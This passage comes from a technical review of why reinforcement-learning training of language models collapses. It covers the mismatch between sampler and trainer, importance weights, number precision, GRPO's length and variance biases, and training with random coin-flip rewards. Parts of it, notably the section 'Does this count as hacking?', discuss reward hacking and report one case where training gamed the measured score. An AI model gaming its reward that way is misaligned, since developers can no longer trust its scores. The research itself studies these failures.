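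These results show that training can collapse without the model exploiting the verifier. The measured reward fell along with the score on separate test problems, so the model wasn't successfully exploiting the verifier during the collapse. An earlier exploit is also an unlikely cause, because the VeXact runs used the same verifier, earned more reward from it and didn't collapse. Any loophole in the verifier was therefore not enough to make these runs collapse without the mismatch.

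The main limitation is that every task was mathematical. The longest reported GRPO comparison ran for more than 1,600 steps, so a slower failure could appear later, even without a mismatch.

The study also doesn't report entropy, so the VeXact runs might have become nearly deterministic while their rewards stayed high. Exact arithmetic wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since Dymetman's small policy collapsed even with exact gradients. The mismatch may still worsen the loss of entropy, since entropy fell sharply when Zheng and colleagues removed their correction.

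### Why both versions of GRPO failed

GRPO's clipping ratio uses each token's probability from when the sampler generated the rollout. The trainer can recompute that probability with the old weights, or the sampler can pass along the probability it used.

Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.30, but the trainer, with the same weights, gives it 0.25. After an update, the trainer gives it 0.275. The ratio of new to old probability is 1.10 if the software recomputes the old probability with the trainer, and 0.92 if it uses the one passed along by the sampler. So the same token appears to have become more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

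In the run with recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps and then partly recovered. It fell again after step 1,610 and was near zero after step 1,665. The run's KL from the previous policy stayed almost flat during the first decline.

The KL estimate didn't reveal the problem, partly because both probabilities in the ratio came from the trainer, so the estimate didn't include the trainer's difference from the sampler. KL also doesn't measure whether a change helps or hurts. Suppose one token's ratio is 1.1 and another's is 0.9. Two common estimators both give an average KL of about 0.005. If the first token has a positive advantage and the second a negative one, both moved in the right direction. Reversing the advantages would mean that both moved in the wrong direction, but it wouldn't change the KL.

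To find the direction of the mismatch, the researchers calculated $-(r-1)A$ for each token, where $r$ is the ratio and $A$ the advantage. This is the token's contribution to the loss, shifted so that it equals zero when the probability hasn't changed. With vLLM, the average stayed near zero when they used the sampler's old probabilities, but moved away from zero when they used the trainer's recomputed ones, more so for tokens with negative advantages. With VeXact, the two calculations agreed. The recomputed probabilities therefore introduced a systematic bias that the overall KL didn't show.

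In the run with passed-along probabilities, the ratio used the sampler's real probability, but the gradient still came from the trainer's calculations. An update could therefore raise a token's probability in the trainer without raising it in the sampler. When training follows an unintended signal like this without exploiting the verifier, Dong and colleagues would call it objective-level hacking.

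In the first 10 steps of a run on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the researchers found that the probability of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction from the one the advantage indicated. With VeXact, they found no such tokens. This is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that moves one token's probability in the right direction can move another's in the wrong direction, even with exact arithmetic. The 17.3% figure comes from the start of training, so it doesn't prove that these movements caused the later decline.

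### Correcting the mismatch with importance weights

Importance sampling corrects for rollouts being generated by a different policy from the one being trained. It multiplies each token's update by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. In the earlier example, the weights are 0.60/0.62 = 0.968 for the first token and 0.40/0.38 = 1.053 for the second. The average change in the first token's logit becomes 0.62 × 0.968 × 0.40 − 0.38 × 1.053 × 0.60, which is zero, so the drift disappears.

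The exact weight for a whole response is the product of its token weights, which can become so large that a few responses dominate the update. Engineers limit this by truncating or masking large weights. If the limit is 3, truncation reduces a weight of 10 to 3, while masking drops that part of the update. Both methods make the updates less noisy but bring back some bias.

Many systems apply a separate weight to each token instead. This avoids huge products but ignores how earlier tokens changed the chance of reaching the current position. Li and Liu (2025), in a follow-up to *When Speed Kills Stability*, calculated that the bias of token-level weights can grow with the square of the response length. Whole-response weights don't have this bias, but their variance can grow exponentially with length.

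Zheng and colleagues show that token-level weights are a good approximation when the sampler and trainer are close. The approximation replaces the product of the token ratios with 1 plus the sum of their differences from 1. If every ratio is 1.001, the exact product for 100 tokens is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. For 10,000 tokens, the exact product is about 22,000 and the approximation is 11.

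In their experiments, basic policy gradient with token-level weights was the most stable method when they made one update per batch. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a technique that makes the trainer use the same experts as the sampler. This reduced the mismatch, but the run still collapsed without the weights.

With several updates per batch, stable training also required clipping and a fixed choice of experts. For two updates, reusing the experts that the trainer had chosen with the old weights worked better. For four or eight, reusing the sampler's choices worked better, and reusing the trainer's choices couldn't keep training stable. Fixing the experts also has a drawback, because it changes the policy that the software is training.

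In the VeXact experiments, a combination of corrections came close to exact arithmetic. The researchers truncated token weights at 2 and discarded responses whose total mismatch was too large, and the resulting reward curve closely followed VeXact's. However, this result depended on choosing suitable limits, and discarding responses can waste useful examples.

### More precise arithmetic

Qi and colleagues reduced the mismatch by switching the number format from BF16 to FP16. Both are 16-bit formats. BF16, which most training uses, has 8 bits for the size of a number and 7 for its precision, while FP16 has 5 for size and 10 for precision. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so FP16 is eight times more precise there. FP16 has a smaller range, so small gradients can round to zero, but training software can avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large factor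 and then dividing the gradients by the same factor.

Their main test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 20% to 80% of the time. A good training method should bring accuracy on these problems close to 100%, so the problems themselves are unlikely to explain a low final score. They ran the BF16 tests of GRPO and token-level weights in two training libraries.

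| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated token weights | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with masked whole-response weights | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. Before training, the model scored about the same on test problems in either format, so FP16 didn't simply make it better at mathematics. FP16 also remained stable where BF16 failed in a run that trained only a small set of added weights and in another that used a model derived from Llama.

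Switching both programs to FP16 also makes the trainer's gradients more precise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the mismatch as VeXact does. Qi and colleagues came closer in another test, where they kept the trainer in BF16 and ran only the sampler in 32-bit arithmetic. Training became fully stable, which suggests that BF16 gradients weren't enough to cause the collapse. But sampling took nearly three times as long.

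### Cancelling the drift

Score centering, Marek and Ryabinin's method, subtracts the drift from each update. In the two-token example, it subtracts the average change of 0.02, which leaves zero. Unlike an importance weight, the subtracted amount doesn't depend on which token the sampler chose, so one rare token can't make it huge. Calculating it exactly would require the sampler's probability for every possible token, so the method instead stores the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens and estimates the rest from the trainer's probabilities.

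Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown with three levels of noise in the sampler's weights. With truncated importance weights, training stayed stable at the lowest level but collapsed around step 180 at the middle level and step 40 at the highest. Only runs with score centering remained stable at the highest level. The Countdown check is exact, so reward exploitation is even less plausible here than in runs with a mathematics answer key. However, the researchers made the mismatch unusually large.

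They also trained a 30B mixture-of-experts model on mathematics. With an ordinary 8-bit sampler, even uncorrected policy gradient was stable over 800 steps and reached 58% training accuracy. When they stored part of the sampler's working memory in 4 bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance weights 51%. With harsher quantization, score centering reached 30%, truncated weights reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

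The success of score centering is good evidence that drift caused the collapses under severe quantization. Marek and Ryabinin expect a mild mismatch to cause the same failure over a longer run, but they didn't have the budget for enough long runs to test this.

A sampler can also differ from the trainer because its weights are out of date. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated this cause from numerical mismatch in another Countdown experiment. One sampler used current weights but 8-bit arithmetic, and another used ordinary arithmetic but kept its initial weights for 40 training steps. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 8.2% of the test problems before training and 46.5% after training with current weights and ordinary arithmetic.

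| Correction | Test accuracy with 8-bit sampler | Test accuracy with outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering was enough for the 8-bit sampler because the rounding error stayed about the same size. The error from outdated weights, however, grew as the trainer moved away from the sampler. Each biased update increased the gap, which made the next update more biased. With no correction, the model ended up worse than it started, even though the reward was an exact check.

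Importance weights help with outdated rollouts only while the weights remain similar to one another. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with the effective sample size. If half the tokens have a weight of 2 and the other half have a weight of 0, the effective sample size is half the actual sample size. In a Qwen3-1.7B run, it fell below half at step 11, the same step at which the run began to depart from normal training. Li and colleagues solve this by copying the current model weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls this low.

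### Smaller training steps

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the mismatch is a problem of optimization as well as arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with one update per batch. Around step 300, accuracy collapsed and the mismatch rose sharply. The gradient norm had also been growing, which they interpret as noise replacing useful signal.

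When the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth, the mismatch stayed low. If the mismatch came only from fixed rounding errors, the size of the training steps shouldn't have mattered. They suspect that large, noisy updates move the model to regions where small rounding errors have larger effects, but they haven't tested this.

A low learning rate from the start would slow training, so they reduce it only after a sudden increase in response length, which they treat as a warning sign. In these runs, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They proved an upper bound on the gradient error from the mismatch that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold.

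The schedule repeatedly halves the learning rate until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. The time between cuts is about 1.8 times the number of steps before responses suddenly lengthen, which happened near step 110 for the 4B model. Halving every 125 or 204 steps prevented collapse in that model, but halving every 250 steps only delayed it. A similar schedule also stabilized an 8B model. Zhang and colleagues chose the factor of 1.8 from these two models, so it may not suit other models.

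They also give a general reason for smaller steps. When the learning rate is small, progress per step shrinks in proportion to the rate, while the harm from random noise shrinks with its square. Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore leaves about a tenth of the progress but only a hundredth of the harm. This argument is weaker for drift, because part of the effect of a steady bias shrinks only in proportion to the rate. Smaller steps can also prevent instability from other causes, so their success doesn't show that the mismatch caused the collapse.

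Some of Zhang and colleagues' results conflict with those of Qi and colleagues. In Zhang and colleagues' 4B model, truncated token weights prevented collapse, but FP16 and the other importance-weight methods didn't. Truncated token weights had failed in Qi and colleagues' BF16 tests. The two studies used different models and problems, so neither FP16 nor a particular kind of weight appears to prevent collapse in every setting. FP16 also leaves a small mismatch, and running the 4B model with VeXact would show whether that mismatch caused the collapse.

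Li and colleagues found that the rounding error stays constant, which also seems to conflict with the claim that the mismatch grows during training. Zhang and colleagues made only one update per batch and measured both programs with the same weights, so outdated weights can't explain the growth in their runs. The results more likely differ because Li and colleagues followed their models for only 40 steps, while the 4B model collapsed around step 300.

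## When the update formula rewards something unintended

The software copies the trainer's weights to the sampler before each batch, so rounding alone doesn't explain why the gap between their probabilities often grows during a run. Dong and colleagues propose that the update formula contains an unintended signal, which training follows much as it would follow a faulty reward. They call this objective-level hacking. Their proposal makes it harder to separate hacking from instability, because a model could learn something nobody wanted even if the verifier made no mistakes.

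### How the mismatch changes the objective

GRPO's objective adds up a contribution from each token. Without clipping and the KL penalty, the contribution of token $t$ in rollout $i$ is

$$X_{i,t}=\frac{\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i}{G\,|o_i|},$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability now over its probability before the update. The intended objective $J$ is the average of $\sum X_{i,t}$ over rollouts that follow the trainer's probabilities. But the sampler generates the rollouts, so each token appears too often or too rarely by a factor of

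$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{sampler}}}{\pi_{\text{trainer}}},$$

with both probabilities calculated from the same weights. The objective that training actually optimizes is therefore about $\mathbb E_{\text{trainer}}\big[\sum X_{i,t}\,w_{i,t}\big]$, and it differs from the intended one by $\mathbb E_{\text{trainer}}\big[\sum X_{i,t}(w_{i,t}-1)\big]$.

At any position, the average of $w$ under the trainer's probabilities is $\sum_a \pi_{\text{trainer}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(a)}$. This is the sum of the sampler's probabilities, which is 1. The difference is therefore a covariance:

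$$J'\approx J+\sum_{i,t}\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{trainer}}\big(X_{i,t},\,w_{i,t}\big).$$

For example, suppose a response is a single token. The trainer gives the right token a probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.40, and the tokens' advantages are 1 and −1. Leaving out the constant $G|o_i|$, the intended objective is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If the sampler's probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, the actual objective is 0.24. The factors $w$ are 1.033 and 0.95, and their covariance with the advantages is 0.04, exactly the difference between the two objectives. For longer responses the formula is only approximate, for the same reason that token-level importance weights are.

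When a response has a positive advantage, the extra term strengthens the tokens to which the sampler assigns too high a probability, and it weakens them when the advantage is negative.

The derivation shows that the objective is biased, but not that the bias makes the mismatch grow. The factors $w$ come from the weights before the update, and the update treats them as constants, so the formula doesn't directly reward a larger mismatch. Dong and colleagues suggest that following the extra term moves the model to regions where the two programs disagree more, but only experiments can test this.

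Such a term can also come from sources other than the mismatch. If the software multiplies each token's contribution by any factor $\varphi_{i,t}$, the objective gains $\mathbb E\big[\sum X_{i,t}(\varphi_{i,t}-1)\big]$. Clipping is one example, because a clipped token no longer affects the update, so its factor is zero.

### Experiments on a 30B model

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems with known answers. They measured the mismatch by dividing the trainer's probability for each token in a step by the sampler's, then taking the standard deviation of those ratios. The standard deviation would be zero if the two programs agreed perfectly.

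The first comparison added truncated importance weights to GRPO. These weights correct the update but don't change either program's arithmetic, so they should slow the growth of the mismatch only if the biased objective contributes to it. With the weights, the mismatch grew much more slowly, entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved. But the mismatch still grew, so either the correction was incomplete or something else also contributed to the mismatch.

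The second comparison kept the lower clipping limit at 0.2 and set the upper limit to 0.2, 0.24 or 0.28. Engineers use clipping to stabilize training, yet the mismatch grew fastest with the tightest limit. At step 400, the three runs were clipping 0.35%, 0.28% and 0.13% of tokens. GSPO, which clips whole responses, was clipping 8.5% at the same step without abnormal growth in the mismatch. The number of clipped tokens therefore can't be the most important factor. Dong and colleagues argue that the harm comes from treating tokens within one response differently. This evidence is indirect, because GSPO also calculates its probability ratio differently, and a higher upper limit in GRPO also helps keep entropy up.

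The third set of experiments is the most informative. GSPO was stable, so the researchers looked for changes to its token weights that would bring the growth back. They counted a token as rare if its probability was below 0.1.

| Change to GSPO's token weights | Abnormal growth in the mismatch? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Rare tokens multiplied by 1.2 | Yes |
| Rare tokens multiplied by 2 | Yes, faster |
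| Rare tokens multiplied by 3 | Yes, fastest |
| Rare tokens multiplied by 0 | Yes |
| Every token multiplied by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 | No |

As the mismatch grew in the reweighted runs, the model's performance fell and didn't recover. The verifier, the problems and the model were the same in every run, so the reweighting caused the decline. Ignoring rare tokens had a similar effect to strengthening them, so the problem wasn't simply that rare tokens had too much influence.

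The random weights test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Random errors cancel when averaged over many tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, the average random weight typically differs from 1 by only 0.002, but a factor of 1.2 on rare tokens pushes in the same direction however many tokens there are. The comparison is fair for the factor of 1.2 because it disturbs each rare token about as much as a typical random weight does. It doesn't rule out that much stronger noise could also cause a collapse.

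For the run with a factor of 2, Dong and colleagues also tracked a simplified version of the extra term, the sum of the advantages of all the rare tokens in a batch. Suppose a group has one correct rollout with an advantage of 1.73 and three wrong ones with −0.58 each. If every rollout contains 10 rare tokens, the sum is zero. If the correct one contains 20 and the others still contain 10, the sum is about 17, although accuracy hasn't changed. In the reweighted run, this sum grew abnormally compared with ordinary GSPO. We would expect this if training were following the extra term, though the researchers left out part of the run when they calculated the trend.

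Biased weights aren't always harmful. Luo and colleagues' STARE method, which strengthens surprising tokens in good responses only when entropy is low, improved long runs. However, they tested it on models without mixture-of-experts layers, which Dong and colleagues expect to be less sensitive to such distortions.

### A loop between the mismatch and the objective

Dong and colleagues suggest that a collapse is hard to reverse because the mismatch and the biased objective make each other worse. Neither restarting from an earlier checkpoint nor changing the order of the training data prevented the collapse.

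The loop starts with rare tokens, where the two programs' probabilities differ most. Because the sampler chooses the tokens, those that appear in rollouts tend to be ones to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does. Suppose the trainer gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.010, while the sampler gives one 0.012 and the other 0.008. The sampler's errors average zero, but it picks the first token more often, so over many picks between the two, its probability for the chosen token averages 1.04 times the trainer's. If the errors were three times as large, with sampler probabilities of 0.016 and 0.004, the average would be 1.36, and the excess over 1 would be nine times as large.

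On this account, a larger mismatch distorts the weights of rare tokens more, which biases the objective, and training on the biased objective increases the mismatch further. The random weights in the third set of experiments had no such effect because they didn't depend on which tokens the sampler overrated.

In the reweighted runs, the mismatch started to rise before entropy or the gradient norm became unusual. This makes the mismatch a useful early warning and is consistent with the loop. But the order alone doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the other changes, since something else in the model could have caused all of them.

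Zhang and colleagues blame gradient noise and step size instead. In their 4B model, most importance-weight corrections delayed the collapse but made it worse, which suggests that correcting the formula isn't always enough. Dong and colleagues could still be right, because the corrections leave some bias in place, and the smaller steps that did prevent collapse would also slow any movement towards an unintended signal. However, the random-weight experiment is evidence against the idea that noise alone makes the mismatch grow, at least in the 30B model.

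Dong and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover every collapse, and that the choice of model, data, sampling software and hardware may each cause different kinds of instability. They describe the link between the distortions and the growing mismatch as a statistical correlation, although they promise a causal account in the abstract. The reweighting experiments show that biased weights can make the mismatch grow, but not how much of the growth in an ordinary GRPO run comes from this mechanism.

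### Why GRPO favours long wrong answers

GRPO has another bias that doesn't depend on rounding or the sampler. GRPO divides each response's contribution by the response's length, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this favours long answers when the model is wrong.

Take two wrong responses from the same group, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000. Both have a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.58. After dividing by length, each token gets the following weight:

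- in the short response, −0.58/100 = −0.0058
- in the long response, −0.58/1,000 = −0.00058

The update therefore lowers the probability of each token in the short response ten times as strongly. Over many updates, short wrong answers become rarer than long ones, even though the verifier gave both the same score. Among correct answers, the bias favors short ones, because their tokens get the larger increase.

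The policy gradient of the average reward sums over a response's tokens without dividing by their number. To restore this, Liu, Chen and colleagues divided by the same constant for every response instead of by the response's length. They also stopped dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, and called the resulting method Dr. GRPO.

They compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO reached a similar reward without this continued growth, and its wrong answers on five benchmarks were much shorter. The researchers also found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers copied it from pretraining,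 where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from removing the division by length, because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a study of the Countdown puzzle, dividing by the standard deviation also made responses longer early in training. When the researchers trained separately on positive and negative advantages, only the negative ones caused the increase.

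Other results suggest that the length bias can be small. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers on 100 grade-school problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at about 212. Wrong answers were already longer before training, perhaps because harder problems need more writing. So the division by length may not fully explain why a GRPO-trained model's wrong answers are longer than its correct ones in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026).

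The same division by length can also make responses shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the bias matters little in GRPO because the updates from correct and wrong responses roughly balance. GSPO clips more tokens, and with a higher upper clipping limit it removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones. When they trained the same vision-language model with both methods, responses got longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO.

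Multiplying each response's loss by its length removed the bias. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a version of the model that Dong and colleagues used, the average response grew from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens, and average accuracy on two AIME contests rose from 68% to 80%. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data also prevented the shrinkage, even under ordinary GSPO.

This complicates Dong and colleagues' account, because GSPO was their stable baseline. Their "intended objective" already divides by length, so it isn't the same as average reward. GSPO's bias can shorten responses and reduce accuracy without making the mismatch grow, so a biased objective is not enough to cause that kind of collapse. The bias may have to treat tokens within a response differently from one another, as clipping and the reweighting of rare tokens do.

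Removing the division also has drawbacks. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's gradients are noisier. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, describes responses that kept growing, even on simple questions the model already answered correctly, and attributes this to the alternative of weighting all tokens equally. Doubling the length limit to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely improved the reward. In theory, equal weighting doesn't favour longer responses when the reward is the same, so the growth may have had another cause.

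### Dividing by the standard deviation

The other division that Dr. GRPO removes, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, changes how much weight each problem gets. Let $p$ be the chance of solving a prompt. For a policy with a single logit that sets $p$, the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so in a large group, dividing by it leaves a gradient of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that this is the gradient of a different objective, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$.

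This objective gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. A small gain in accuracy counts about five times as much at 1% as it does at 50%. On a single prompt, the objective always rises with accuracy, but across several prompts it can score a less accurate policy higher. Suppose one policy answers each of two prompts correctly 60% of the time, for a total score of 3.54. Another always answers the first correctly and gets the second right 15% of the time. Its average accuracy is 57.5%, but its total score is 3.94. Training could therefore prefer the less accurate policy even with a perfect verifier.

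### Does this count as hacking?

Moya and colleagues test for reward hacking by comparing two moments in a training run. They count the change as hacking if the measured reward has risen while correctness has fallen.

The collapses that Dong and colleagues study don't usually pass this test, because the measured reward falls along with accuracy. GRPO's long wrong answers don't pass it either, because they still earn zero and the measured reward was about the same with and without the bias. If the developers also wanted short answers, the extra length would be a failure, but it wouldn't have gained the model any reward.

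Changes to the update can produce real reward hacking in other cases. For example, when He and colleagues left unfinished responses out of the update, overall accuracy fell. Leaving them out changed which responses the score covered, whereas clipping and rounding change only how strongly each token affects the update.

One can still reasonably argue for using the word "hacking" more broadly. A consistent bias made the mismatch grow, though random noise didn't, and the quantity that the bias favoured increased during training. Dong and colleagues, in a summary for non-specialists, describe this as a hidden preference in the objective. The example with two problems makes the analogy closer, because $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ and average accuracy are a hackable pair if we apply Skalse and colleagues' definition to whole objectives instead of rewards.

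A biased update differs from a faulty reward in two ways that matter for finding the cause of a collapse. A faulty reward gives an exploit a high score whichever algorithm trains the model, so someone can find the exploit by reading high-scoring responses. When the update is biased but the verifier scores every response correctly, there is no such exploit to find. The extra term introduced by the bias also changes with the policy, the clipping limits and the software, so the policy has no fixed score to maximize.

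The remedies also differ. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, replacing the verifier removed the shortcut without any change to the update formula. Replacing the sampler prevented the collapse in the VeXact experiments, which kept the same verifier. If "hacking" covered both problems, even a consistent rounding error would count, and the claim that instability requires hacking would be almost true by definition. It is more useful to treat objective-level hacking as a cause of instability that resembles reward hacking but can occur when the reward can't be gamed.

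## Training on random rewards

A biased update can move a model in an unintended direction even when the verifier makes no mistakes, but in an ordinary run this movement is hard to distinguish from learning. Random rewards make it easier to distinguish because they leave nothing to learn. If a fair coin flip determines the reward for each response, any systematic change in the policy must come from the algorithm or from tendencies the model already had.

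### Why a coin flip makes a good test

A coin-flip reward averages 0.5 for every policy, so no policy can exploit it. The reward curve stays near 0.5 even if the model collapses, so researchers have to look for a collapse in entropy, gradient size and accuracy on separate problems.

The expected policy gradient is also zero, as Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025). A response's advantage depends only on the coin flips, so the same response is as likely to get an advantage of 1 as of −1, and the updates cancel on average. GRPO's divisions by response length and standard deviation change the size of each update but don't affect this. Clipping can break the cancellation because it keeps or drops an update depending on how far the token's probability has already moved.

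Although the expected update is zero, each batch still pushes the policy in a random direction, and these pushes can accumulate. If they are independent and equally large, 100 of them typically move the policy ten times as far as one. An improvement or decline in a single run may therefore be noise, so researchers need several runs with different random seeds to identify a systematic effect.

### Gains that depend on the model

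In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. Rewarding incorrect answers also produced large gains. But Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the rewards that worked for Qwen.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which leaves more room for the probability of likely tokens to rise than for that of rare ones. On this account, training strengthens whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often writes code as part of its reasoning, without running it. With spurious rewards (rewards that carry little, no or wrong information about the right answer), the share of responses containing such code grew from 65% to over 90%. If responses with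 code are right more often, accuracy can rise even though the reward never identifies a correct answer.

Oertell and colleagues dispute that random rewards reliably improve reasoning. They compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient without clipping, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose only under true rewards. With PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, accuracy changed considerably under random rewards, but GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. Noise alone could produce one rise and one fall, so this result doesn't establish a systematic gain or loss.

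They also tested a bandit with two equally good arms. GRPO drifted towards whichever arm the starting policy preferred, while REINFORCE didn't. This is consistent with Shao and colleagues' claim that GRPO can favour existing habits, but the two groups disagree about whether that reliably makes a language model more accurate.

The language-model experiments are hard to compare. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, used a different set of training problems, halved the batch size to 64 and cut the learning rate to a fifth of Shao and colleagues' value. A lower learning rate reduces random movement, but it probably doesn't fully explain the flat curves, since GRPO moved a long way in the same study.

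### Entropy falls with clipping and rises without it

To test the role of clipping, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems, with a fair coin flip as the reward. Each batch had 128 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, and they used no KL penalty. They did several runs with a clipping limit of 0.2 and several without clipping.

Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

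Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, which is hard to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' explanation. Chen and colleagues also tried tighter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs for each. Some runs failed to improve, and those that did improve reached about 70% accuracy under either limit. Reducing the group to eight rollouts made the results vary more between runs, though most runs still improved.

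Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that clipping can't be the source of the gains. They calculate that the unclipped update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes to it. This argument is weak because they compare only the sizes of the two, not their directions. The unclipped update is noise that averages out over many rollouts, while even a small bias in a consistent direction adds up. If each rollout contributed 1 unit of bias and 17 units of independent noise, the bias would overtake the typical noise after about 290 rollouts, and each batch contained 2,048. The accuracy gains in runs without clipping are much better evidence for their conclusion.

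### How noise with no direction changes entropy

Cui and colleagues' covariance formula can't explain either entropy trend. It predicts that entropy falls when likely responses have higher advantages than unlikely ones. With coin-flip rewards, both have an average advantage of zero, so the expected covariance is zero and the formula predicts constant entropy on average. The formula leaves out clipping and includes only effects proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Chen and colleagues calculated the next term, which is proportional to $\eta^2$.

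A policy with two options shows where this term comes from. Let the options have probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, and let $z=\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$ be the difference between their logits. The first and second derivatives of the entropy are

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-\beta(1-\beta)\,z,\qquad \frac{d^2H}{dz^2}=-\beta(1-\beta)\big[1+(1-2\beta)z\big].$$

A random reward changes $z$ by some amount $\delta$, and an increase is as likely as a decrease of the same size. For small changes, the average effect on entropy is

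$$\mathbb E[\Delta H]\approx\frac{dH}{dz}\,\mathbb E[\delta]+\frac12\,\frac{d^2H}{dz^2}\,\mathbb E[\delta^2].$$

The first term corresponds to the covariance formula and is zero because increases and decreases cancel. The second term doesn't cancel, because $\delta^2$ is positive for both.

Chen and colleagues model the update as natural policy gradient with groups of $G$ rollouts. For two options, this gives $\mathbb E[\delta^2]=\eta^2(1-2^{1-G})/\big(G\beta(1-\beta)\big)$. The factor $1-2^{1-G}$ is the chance that the coins in a group don't all agree, since a group with identical rewards produces no update. Substituting this into the second term gives

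$$\mathbb E[\Delta H]\approx-\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{2G}\,\eta^2\,\Phi,\qquad \Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

(The main text of the paper gives a constant twice as large, but the proof in its appendix supports this one.)

Entropy falls on average when $\beta$ is between 0.176 and 0.824, where $\Phi$ is positive, and rises on average outside that range. With 16 rollouts, the expected change in entropy is $-0.031\eta^2$ for a 50–50 policy and $+0.024\eta^2$ for a 90–10 policy.

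Larger pushes make the reason easier to see. A 50–50 policy has an entropy of 0.69. If a push changes $z$ by 1 in either direction, the split becomes 73–27 and entropy drops to 0.58. A 95–5 policy has an entropy of 0.20. A push towards the common option lowers this to 0.09, while an equal push towards the rare one raises it to 0.38. The average of these two results is 0.24, higher than the original 0.20. A nearly certain policy has little entropy left to lose, so random pushes raise its entropy on average.

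Chen and colleagues proved a version of this result for any number of options and checked whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B was in the range where entropy should rise. They sampled 64 responses to each of 500 problems and estimated a negative $\Phi$ for 358 of the problems. This fits the rising entropy in the runs without clipping. However, the estimate is rough because the general formula sums over all possible responses, and 64 samples cover almost none of them.

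The theorem predicts the direction of the change better than its size. When Chen and colleagues use the optimizer's learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ as $\eta$, their bounds imply that each unclipped update changes expected entropy by less than $10^{-7}$. A thousand updates would then change it by less than 0.0001, too little to notice on a training curve. But the learning rate can't be substituted for $\eta$, because $\eta$ controls how far logits move, while the learning rate controls how far weights move, and every weight can affect many logits.

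### The upper and lower limits have opposite effects

The 95–5 policy also shows how the upper and lower clipping limits each affect entropy. Suppose clipping strictly limits changes in the rare option's probability to 20%, so it can't rise above 0.06 or fall below 0.04. The table shows what happens when a push changes $z$ by 1, with both directions equally likely. Entropy starts at 0.199.

| Limits in force | Rare option after a push down | Rare option after a push up | Average entropy afterwards |
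|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.236 |
| Upper only | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.161 |
| Lower only | 0.040 | 0.125 | 0.273 |
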